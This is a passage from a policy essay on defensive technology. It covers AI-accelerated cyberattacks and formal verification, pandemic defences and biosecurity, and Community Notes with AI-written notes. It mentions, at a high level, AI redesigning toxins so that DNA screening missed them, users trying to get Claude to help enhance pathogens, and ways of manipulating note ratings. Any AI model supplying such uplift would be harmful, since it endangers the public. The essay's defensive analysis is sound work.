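Murphy and Stone think that arguments about the overall balance overlook most organisations. Large technology companies can hire security teams and use better tools. But what they call "trailing-edge organizations" rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

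Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows that money alone doesn't solve the problem. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and its staff began patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An internal audit had warned the company about its patching years earlier.

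Most organisations with poor security have escaped such disasters, partly because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose breaking into a small clinic would bring in $5,000 on average but require $20,000 of expert labour. The clinic is fairly safe even if its software is years out of date. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $500, the clinic becomes an attractive target, even though its defences haven't changed.

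AI can also turn the description of a newly patched flaw into an exploit more quickly, which gives slow organisations less time to update. Murphy and Stone expect it to make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on human habits such as reused code and regular working hours. Fear of arrest would then deter fewer people.

Their paper, published in August 2025, before Mythos, argues from surveys and past cases and includes no experiment of its own. The attacks that Google described in November 2026 fit its prediction, since they used flaws that already had patches. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, these organisations never reach the level of effort at which further effort benefits defence more than attack.

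A clinic could pay a large cloud company to host its records. It would no longer have to patch its own servers and would probably be safer, but it would depend on that company, much as email users came to depend on a few providers for protection against spam. AI may therefore make software defence stronger but less decentralised.

### The cost of hurrying

Faster patching carries its own risk, because hurried patches can break the systems they are supposed to protect. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose communications failure grounded flights for hours. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts cited in the article blame the number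 of urgent patches for some of the outages and warn that rushed changes to core systems can fail.

The evidence about what caused any particular outage is weaker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or hostile. According to The Straits Times, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruptions, but this general remark doesn't show what caused any one outage.

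Installing more patches raises the risk of an outage, whatever caused the ones in November. If each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs five separate patches a month has about a 5% chance of an outage that month. With 100 patches, the chance rises to 63%. Testing each patch for longer reduces that risk but leaves the flaw open while the tests run, and a hospital can reasonably fear both an outage caused by a patch and one caused by a criminal.

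### Writing software with fewer flaws

Defenders could escape this dilemma by writing software with fewer flaws, for example by using a memory-safe language. Older languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory the programmer intended, which causes many of the most serious flaws. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Google reported in 2024 that, after it began writing most new Android code in safer languages, memory errors had fallen from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities to 24% in five years. It did this without rewriting most of the old code.

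Memory-safe languages don't give complete protection. Mythos found a memory error in a program written in one. Carlini and colleagues explain that programmers sometimes have to switch off the language's protections, for instance when their code deals directly with hardware. A memory-safe language also can't stop a programmer from forgetting to require a password.

Formal verification can rule out a wider range of mistakes. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do, and then a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Testing covers only the inputs that are tried, even if there are a million of them.

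Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most software. The researchers who verified seL4, a small operating-system core, in 2009 needed about 20 person-years to prove roughly 8,700 lines of code correct. A modern browser has tens of millions of lines. AI could change this because it can write the proofs. A bad proof does no harm if the checker rejects it, so users don't have to trust the AI or the company that made it.

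Buterin bases much of his optimism about software on this possibility. In May 2026 he responded to people who thought AI would make secure code impossible, saying he had "a much more optimistic take" and citing AI-assisted verification as a major reason. He proposed verifying a small core that handles the most important work and isolating the less important code around it, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*. In September he rejected the view that AI-assisted attacks would inevitably destroy cryptocurrency security and argued that the same technology could make software safer, as Haberler's *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt* (2026) reported.

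His proposal answers the critics better than a faster race to patch would. An attacker with a more powerful AI still can't find a kind of flaw that a correct proof has ruled out. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case, though the company specialises in formal methods. Work on such proofs for everyday software has started. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* mentions a programme that is paying for machine-checked proofs of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

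But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in alphabetical order, a program that discards every name and returns an empty list meets the specification. The programmer should also have required the new list to contain the same names as the old one. Even if an AI writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to check that the specification describes what people want. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, suggests using programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that more people can make this check.

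The proof may also rest on software or hardware that nobody has verified. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a file-compression program that someone had proved correct in Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. The test found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run. In 2018, researchers revealed that attackers could steal secrets by exploiting the shortcuts most modern processors take to work faster, even when the software contained no mistakes.

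Old systems are the hardest to verify. Their owners may have lost the source code, or may never have had a clear description of what the software should do. A water company could replace an old system with one designed to be verified, but it would have to pay for the new equipment and keep the water running during the change. Making proofs easier to produce does little to solve either problem.

### A lasting advantage and a dangerous transition

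Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have an advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI's effects are too varied to say which side it helps more overall. Evidence since then suggests that this depends mainly on who maintains the software and how quickly they can change it.

For a well-funded product such as Firefox, further improving defence probably already costs less than further improving attacks. Its developers can search the code before release, and one patch protects every user who installs it. They can also change the design so that an attacker needs several flaws at once. Attackers probably have the cost advantage against old industrial systems, where AI may find each additional flaw at little cost but, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, flaws can remain unpatched for years.

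Software defence can also work without a central operator, though less easily than encryption does. Any developer can run an open-source bug-finder, but most people rely on a few companies for updates, and the first defenders to use Mythos needed Anthropic's permission. Verification fits d/acc best, because a verified program needs fewer emergency updates from its maker and anyone can check the proof if it is published.

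Carlini and colleagues expect stronger AI to favour defenders eventually, though they think attackers might have the advantage in the short term. They compare it to fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer usually finds only a crash, which someone with expertise then has to turn into an attack, while Mythos can both find the flaw and write the attack.

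The transition may also happen more than once. Mythos found flaws that people and older tools had missed for years, and a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos missed. Each big improvement could then start a new race to repair software that had seemed safe. Defenders would win only if they installed patches before attackers gained access to the new model. Supporters of d/acc might therefore achieve more by paying open-source maintainers, replacing old equipment and verifying the most important code than by funding another tool to find flaws.

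## Pandemics: vaccines, clean air and engineered pathogens

Vaccines are medicine's closest equivalent to software patches. They prepare the body for a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease) before it arrives, but they are much harder to distribute, and a new one usually takes years to develop. Even so, people have used vaccines and other public health measures to defeat some natural diseases. Critics of d/acc doubt that the same methods would work against an engineered disease.

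### Three successes

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. It was still infecting at least 10 million a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against it. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, so they didn't have to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million.

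This success needed central organisation, since one country that gave up could have reinfected the rest. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine while secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon, which is a good reason to share Buterin's distrust of protectors. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate, because animals don't carry it, its rash is distinctive, and one dose of vaccine protects people for years. Someone designing a pathogen would have no reason to give it these weaknesses.

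Historians disagree about how much clean water achieved. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller credited filtration and chlorination with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees found in 2022 that water treatment had contributed little. Modern trials give firmer evidence. Michael Kremer and colleagues pooled them and found that treating water cuts deaths among young children by about a quarter. A waterworks is a central operator, but only for its own city, and families without one can add chlorine at home.

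Covid vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain authorised the first widely tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the sequence appeared. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year. Ioannidis and colleagues, who assumed that the virus was less deadly, estimated about 2.5 million deaths prevented by late 2024.

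But a few companies made most of the doses, and rich countries bought them first. Watson and colleagues estimated that low-income countries could have avoided another 45% of their Covid deaths that year if each had met an international target of vaccinating a fifth of its people. Much of the speed also came from governments, which ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. So although the Covid vaccines are strong evidence that defence can succeed, they are only weak evidence that it can be decentralised.

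### Cleaning the air

A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few close relatives, while an air filter works against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration traps the particles that carry viruses and bacteria.

In a simple model that engineers use, a person's chance of catching a disease in a shared room is

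P = 1 − e^(−k ÷ Q)

where Q is the amount of clean air supplied each hour, and k combines the number of infectious people present, how much they give off, and how long and how deeply the others breathe. Suppose k ÷ Q is 0.5, which means a 39% chance of infection. Tripling the clean air cuts the chance to 15%. If the disease is so contagious that k ÷ Q is 3, tripling the clean air cuts the chance only from 95% to 63%. So even with three times as much clean air, most people in the more dangerous room would still catch the disease.

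People have built good air cleaners for about $75 each by taping furnace filters to a household fan. One can filter all the air in a typical classroom more than four times an hour, but it is noisy, so people may switch it off.

Ultraviolet light kills pathogens by damaging their genetic material. Conventional ultraviolet light can harm skin and eyes, so it has to be kept away from anyone in the room. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength and barely penetrates living cells. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that people can therefore use it in occupied rooms without immediate harm to skin or eyes. Researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center reported in 2024 that far-UVC had almost eliminated airborne virus in a room where people were working.

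Killing viruses in the air is easier than preventing infections. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in four Australian care homes. The researchers put conventional ultraviolet devices in corridors, dining rooms and other shared spaces, and switched them on and off in alternate periods for about two years. Respiratory infections were 9% lower with the devices on, but a difference that small could easily have been chance. After the trial grew longer than planned, the researchers added an analysis of the long-term trend, which found a statistically significant fall of 12%.

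The devices may have worked well in the shared spaces, but people also infect one another in bedrooms and during close personal care. If residents caught a fifth of their infections in the shared spaces and the devices prevented half of those, total infections would fall by only 10%.

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, found a much larger effect in Danish care homes, but their trial was not randomised. A home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms had 88% fewer infections needing hospital treatment than homes without lamps, after adjusting for age. A second home, with lamps in residents' bedrooms as well, had only 31% fewer, which could have been chance. Kristensen and colleagues take the smaller reduction with more lamps as a sign of bias or statistical noise. One possible cause is that the first home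 cleaned its common rooms every day. The company that made the lamps is among the trial's listed affiliations.

PreMiEr (2026), a research centre at Duke University, reviewed the hospital evidence for far-UVC and found it promising but limited and inconsistent. A French trial in 12 nursing homes should be more informative. Its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, describes 848 devices, some with a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light so that nobody in a home can tell whether its devices are working. Until such trials report, estimates of the lamps' value depend mostly on assumptions. Economic models for Switzerland and Germany put the benefits at 10 to 290 times the cost in a normal winter, but they assume how many infections the lamps would prevent.

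Masks are cheaper still, and each person can decide to wear one. A well-fitting N95 mask filters out at least 95% of airborne particles, but the overall benefit depends heavily on how many people wear masks. In a trial covering about 340,000 adults in Bangladeshi villages during the Covid pandemic, researchers gave out cloth or surgical masks, which leak more than N95s, and encouraged people to use them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed cases with symptoms fell by about 9%.

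### How modest measures can end an outbreak

These measures can stop an outbreak together even if none would alone. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case infects three others, and cleaner air cuts transmission by 45%. Each case then infects 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 people, so the outbreak still grows. If masks independently cut transmission by another 45%, the number falls to 3 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.91, and the outbreak shrinks.

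Starting from 1,000 cases, the outbreak would shrink slowly, infecting nearly 10,000 more people before it died out. A third measure of the same strength would bring the number of people each case infects down to 0.5, and only about 1,000 more people would catch the disease. More contagious diseases need more measures, but the number needed rises slowly. If each case infected six others, three measures would just about hold the outbreak steady and four would end it. Measles, where each case infects around 15 others, would take five.

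In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines defence working this way in 2042. A pandemic that might once have been five times worse than Covid fades within two months. Filters already clean most indoor air, pocket devices test the air for the new virus, and 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The arithmetic is plausible. If each case would otherwise infect three others and the people who follow this advice infect nobody, the number falls to 1.2, and the filters have to cut transmission by only another 17% for the outbreak to shrink. But the devices mostly don't exist yet, and the filters would have to cut transmission by more if people infect others before their device beeps.

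The calculation also depends on the measures working in different places or ways. Suppose half of all transmission happens at home, where people neither wear masks nor clean the air. Elsewhere, masks and air cleaning each stop 90% of transmission, so each alone cuts the total by 45%. Together they stop 99% of transmission outside the home but none inside it, so each case infects about 1.5 people instead of 0.91, and the outbreak grows. Supporters of d/acc would therefore get more from extending clean air into homes than from adding another measure at the office.

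### Early warning and DNA orders

The sooner people notice an outbreak, the fewer cases there are to contain. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier leaves one-sixteenth as many. Infected people often shed a pathogen into the sewers, so one wastewater sample can cover a whole district, including people who feel well. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was paralysed, and offered children an extra vaccine dose.

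Most wastewater tests look for known pathogens. Laboratories can look for new ones by reading all the genetic material in a sample and checking for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. This costs more, because a human virus makes up a tiny share of what is in sewage. It could be especially valuable against a disease that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms, as HIV did for decades before doctors noticed it. Any city can monitor its own sewage, but cities have to share results to learn that the same new virus has appeared in several of them.

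Screening DNA orders is meant to stop an attack before it starts. Many companies that make DNA to order for researchers check whether a requested sequence resembles a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, says synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create modified pathogens. That makes the companies that sell it a useful checkpoint.

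Screening began as a voluntary practice, and a customer whom one company turns away can try another. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how the United States is moving towards compulsory screening, with support from both parties and the industry. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen orders to keep selling to American customers. But Congress may fail to act, and companies might gain too much influence over the rules.

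In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that they had used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer, and that the screening software missed many of the new versions. They warned the software's developers privately, much as people do with security flaws. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This resembles the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, except that the defenders had only a few companies' systems to update.

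Screening fits d/acc less well than filters do. It protects everyone without monitoring everyone, but it works by letting a small number of companies refuse service, and it needs a law to make careless companies take part.

### Attacks that outrun vaccines

A disease can spread around the world in weeks, while even the fastest vaccine in history took most of a year. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days, but that might still be too slow. If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is enough for 20 rounds. Since 3^20 is about 3.5 billion, the disease would run out of people to infect before the first doses arrived.

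Suppose clean air alone cuts transmission by 45%. The outbreak still grows, but 1.65^20 is only about 22,000. If a vaccine arrived on day 100, there would be tens of thousands of cases instead of billions. Even a defence too weak to stop an outbreak can therefore be valuable, because it gives people time to make a better one.

If an attacker released several pathogens at once, each would probably need its own vaccine. Air filters would work against all the airborne ones, but they would do little against diseases that spread mainly through touch, food or insects.

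The worst attack might do most of its damage through fear, because many more people could die if the staff of power stations, water companies and food suppliers stayed at home to avoid infection. Reusable respirators, which seal against the face, would let them keep working. Equipping 50 million essential workers at about $30 each would cost $1.5 billion. A government would have to buy the respirators beforehand, since factories couldn't make that many in the first weeks of a pandemic.

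Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put the practicality objection in its strong form. They argue that AI helps attack "significantly faster than defense", because AI tools can improve as quickly as software does while buildings and factories cannot. They also say that synthesising a pathogen now costs less than $100,000. This is a serious argument, though the price of materials doesn't include the skill needed to use them, and Scharfman and Strahle also regard the problem as "highly tractable". Most of the defences they want can be installed years before an attack, so they don't depend on responding faster than the attacker once one has begun.

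### What AI does for each side

Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Several AI companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Some experts reply that attackers still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

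*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that physical work. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to learn techniques a virologist would use, working with harmless materials. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

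Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, so the result can't rule out a benefit or a disadvantage from AI. The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

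The trial offers much less reassurance about newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. People had tended to attribute the trial's result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. If bad advice was also to blame, newer models have already removed part of the barrier. Only another trial with newer models can show how much of it remains.

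Specialised AI tools raise a different concern, because they may help experts do things that nobody could do before. Scientists have used one to generate the complete genome of a working virus that infects bacteria, not people. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that such work is a reason to build layers of defence before anyone shows that AI can produce an effective weapon. Many of these tools are free to download, and Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

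Some people are trying to misuse general-purpose models. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed, of people who concealed where they were and tried to get Claude to help them make pathogens or toxins more potent, though the cases don't show that anyone made a weapon. They show that a company can catch some suspicious users when it runs the model itself, which it couldn't do if they had downloaded the model.

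Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biological defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Bengio and colleagues also expect AI to be an important part of the answer, by speeding up the detection of pathogens and the development of vaccines and drugs. But designing a Covid vaccine took only a few days out of 326, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved about 1% of the time. The rest went on testing the vaccine, making it and persuading regulators that it was safe.

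AI would help more by shortening those stages, or by finding vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, so that people could test and stockpile them before an outbreak. Attackers face physical delays too, but they don't have to deliver a vaccine to billions of people.

### The cost of defence and who controls it

Once a building has air filters, defending it against another airborne pathogen developed by an attacker costs almost nothing. Missile defence lacks this advantage, because each missile an attacker adds forces the defender to buy more interceptors. Vaccines are more like interceptors, since each new disease usually needs a new vaccine.

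The initial cost is large but affordable. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. One $75 air cleaner for every 900 square feet would cost roughly $8 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. Equipping homes would cost more. Unlike Patriot interceptors, whose only peacetime use is to deter an attack, the cleaners would also prevent some colds and flu every winter, so a school has a reason to buy them even if nobody ever attacks.

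Filters and masks also need no central operator, so a family can clean its own air without permission. But much of the benefit goes to other people. A restaurant that cleans its air also protects its customers' families and colleagues, who don't pay the restaurant for that protection. Owners will therefore probably spend too little on clean air unless somebody subsidises it or building codes require it, as they do with fire safety.

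Stronger AI will probably narrow the defender's advantage at first, because it gives attackers knowledge they lack, while defenders mostly lack installed equipment and factories, which AI can't supply as quickly. That could change if governments soon equipped buildings to clean their air and stockpiled respirators. Better AI can't help a virus pass through a filter, so these defences should lose less of their value as AI improves than defences that depend on recognising a particular pathogen.

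### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse them all. Nobody has made it, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), it could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years.

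Immune systems rely heavily on molecules fitting together to recognise bacteria, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right glove. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants while largely escaping their defences. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out these risks in the journal Science and said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe.

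Some defences should still work against mirror bacteria. Filters catch particles by size, and ultraviolet light damages mirror-image molecules as readily as ordinary ones. Most existing antibiotics probably wouldn't work, but their mirror images should. Researchers can check this without making mirror bacteria, because a mirror-image drug should affect ordinary bacteria as the ordinary drug would affect mirror bacteria. When they tested mirror images of four antibiotics on ordinary bacteria, they saw almost no effect, so the original drugs would probably fail against mirror bacteria. Early experiments in mice also suggest that vaccines against mirror-image molecules are possible.

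But these measures would mainly protect people. WHO says that developing and delivering treatments for every affected species, and for the environment, would probably be impossible. Nobody can filter the air over a forest or vaccinate the insects that pollinate crops. If the scientists' fears are right, mirror life is the clearest example yet of a danger that would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

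Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They would treat medical countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies". They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so, and to work openly with China and other scientific powers. They argue that secrecy would make rivals suspect a weapons programme and perhaps start their own.

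Critics of d/acc are right about mirror life, because building defences faster would not be enough and some people would have to give up a line of research. But the restriction could be narrow. WHO does not regard individual mirror-image molecules as a focus of concern, and they may be useful as longer-lasting medicines. Chemists can probably make enough of them without a living mirror cell, so the world would lose little by not creating one. Creating mirror life would also take large investments and major technical advances, so for now only a few well-funded laboratories could attempt it. Governments and funders can watch those laboratories without controlling everyone's access to AI.

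Scientists have begun to limit their own work on mirror life. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving difficult even though experts largely agree on the aim. One problem is deciding how much to prohibit, since some scientists want to ban mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins but could also be useful for producing drugs.

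A narrow ban will also become harder to enforce if AI and cheaper equipment let smaller groups do the work. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before somebody creates a mirror organism, so governments might not learn that the ban had failed until one existed.

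## Community Notes and AI persuasion: defending public debate

A defence against misleading claims is harder to build than an air filter that traps viruses, because people first have to agree on which claims are misleading. Community Notes, Buterin's favourite example of information defence, is designed to find that agreement without appointing anyone to decide. In his 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that it was "continuing to shine" and classed it among tools built for highly adversarial environments.

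### How a note gets published

Ordinary users of X can sign up to contribute to Community Notes. Contributors can write a short note under a post they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. New contributors can only rate notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that they earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts.

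A simple vote would let the larger faction win. Twitter, as X was then called, began with something close to that in 2021, publishing a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it, which they developed at the company. Nobody has to state their politics. An algorithm looks for patterns in past ratings and gives each rater and each note a position on a scale of viewpoints. It predicts each rating as

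r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where r is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. The first term, μ, is a global average, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and i_n measures how helpful the note is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. In the original design, Twitter published a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

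Suppose the same 20 people rate two notes. Fifteen have a viewpoint of +1 and five have −1. They are all equally generous, so i_u is 0. The global average is 0.3.

| | Helpful ratings from the 15 | Helpful ratings from the 5 | Overall approval | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 12 (80%) | 4 (80%) | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 15 (100%) | 1 (20%) | 80% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the smaller one, which matches their ratings. Only note A passes the threshold, although a simple vote would treat the notes alike. The actual calculation also penalises large values, which lowers both scores a little without changing the result.

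Those penalties matter more if only one side rates the note. If the 15 are the only people to rate note B and all of them like it, the formula has to account for an extra 0.7, which could come from the note's quality or from shared viewpoint. The algorithm penalises i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes most of the 0.7 to viewpoint and leaves i_n at about 0.1. More supporters from the same side would barely raise i_n.

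X has since started holding promising notes for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and longer if a separate model predicts that a note will soon lose its status. It also now checks whether randomly chosen raters score a note much lower than the people who found it on their own.

### Effects on belief and sharing

In April 2022 Wojcik and colleagues surveyed nearly 16,000 Twitter users. They showed some people misleading posts alone and others the same posts with notes. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by the new algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, while those chosen by the 84% rule reduced it by 22%.

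The company also ran an experiment on Twitter itself, randomly choosing who would see notes. People who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. This is strong evidence because people were using Twitter as they normally would. However, the researchers were evaluating their own employer's product.

Notes seem better at correcting a claim than at discrediting the post that made it. In the survey, notes had no clear effect on whether people called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accepted the correction but still felt that the post expressed a larger truth.

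Outside researchers later compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the post's lifetime. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note appeared. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online disinformation and extremism, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. It adds that the system struggles most in fast-moving crises.

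### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. In a sample from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field test of AI-written notes, 18% of the notes written by people were ever rated helpful. Many of the rest may have been wrong, unnecessary or duplicates of better notes. But an accurate note also fails if one side won't accept it. A note correcting a false claim of election fraud, for example, needs approval from people who usually agree with those making the claim. Wojcik and colleagues recognised that the system might work best on trivial topics, though they had seen it produce good notes on contentious ones.

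X could lower the threshold, but it would then publish more notes that one side considers biased. ISD thinks this could erode the trust that makes notes effective. Both sides can also believe the same mistake, so a note they agree on may still be wrong.

Published notes can also disappear as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examines this process. Sometimes people organise those ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had been public, but it lost that status after about a day. The journal's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. These appeals don't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but they show that people try to manipulate the ratings.

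A subtler attacker would pose as the other side. If the five dissenters in the example were fake accounts that had built up the right rating history and then approved note B, its score would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. X makes this harder by requiring verified phone numbers and by giving less influence to people whose ratings often disagree with the eventual verdict. The second measure may also discourage honest dissent.

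### When AI writes the notes

AI can most obviously help with speed and coverage. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI models both write notes but only people rate them. The models would then learn from the ratings to write notes that people with different views accept. X adopted this division of labour.

The models were competent but not clearly better than people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of the AI writer's notes were rated helpful, compared with 18% of people's notes. The AI still did better than about 85% of individual human writers, which suggests that a minority of very good writers raise the human average. Raters also judged a smaller share of the AI's notes to be unhelpful. Its helpful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to earn that status, compared with 5.9 hours for people's. The comparison slightly disadvantages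 the AI, which had to submit its notes later and so received fewer ratings.

The larger gain was in quantity. AI writers increased the number of publicly displayed notes by 86%, according to X's own figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Most of their successful notes were on posts for which nobody else had proposed one. Notes written by people still do well on subjects that change quickly or need careful judgement.

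However, people still have to rate all these notes. Ratings were scarce even in the early data that Wojcik and colleagues used, where the median note had four and the algorithm required five. If AI doubles the number of proposed notes and the total number of ratings stays the same, each note receives half as many on average. X now uses models to steer raters towards the notes most likely to succeed, which saves some of their time. The shortage resembles the one in software security, where AI found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them.

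X could remove the shortage by letting AI rate notes as well. But whoever ran the AI raters would then decide what counted as agreement between people, and the notes would lose their main claim to legitimacy.

### Dependence on the owner

Note-writing has already become more centralised. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) says that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, and that X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies conspiracy theories about elections. DiResta has studied election rumours for years, has supported the idea of Community Notes since 2022, and has built an AI writer of her own.

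The rating rule makes it hard for a biased writer to publish one-sided notes, but it doesn't stop the writer from ignoring certain posts. If people write fewer notes because they expect AI to write them, X's choice of which posts its own writers cover will matter more.

X publishes the algorithm and the data behind it, so outsiders can check whether the company applies its own rules. This limits the owner's power, and it is unusual. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and introduce its own version of Community Notes, which now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes. According to ISD, neither company has published its algorithm, so outsiders can't rerun the calculation to see why a note appeared or didn't.

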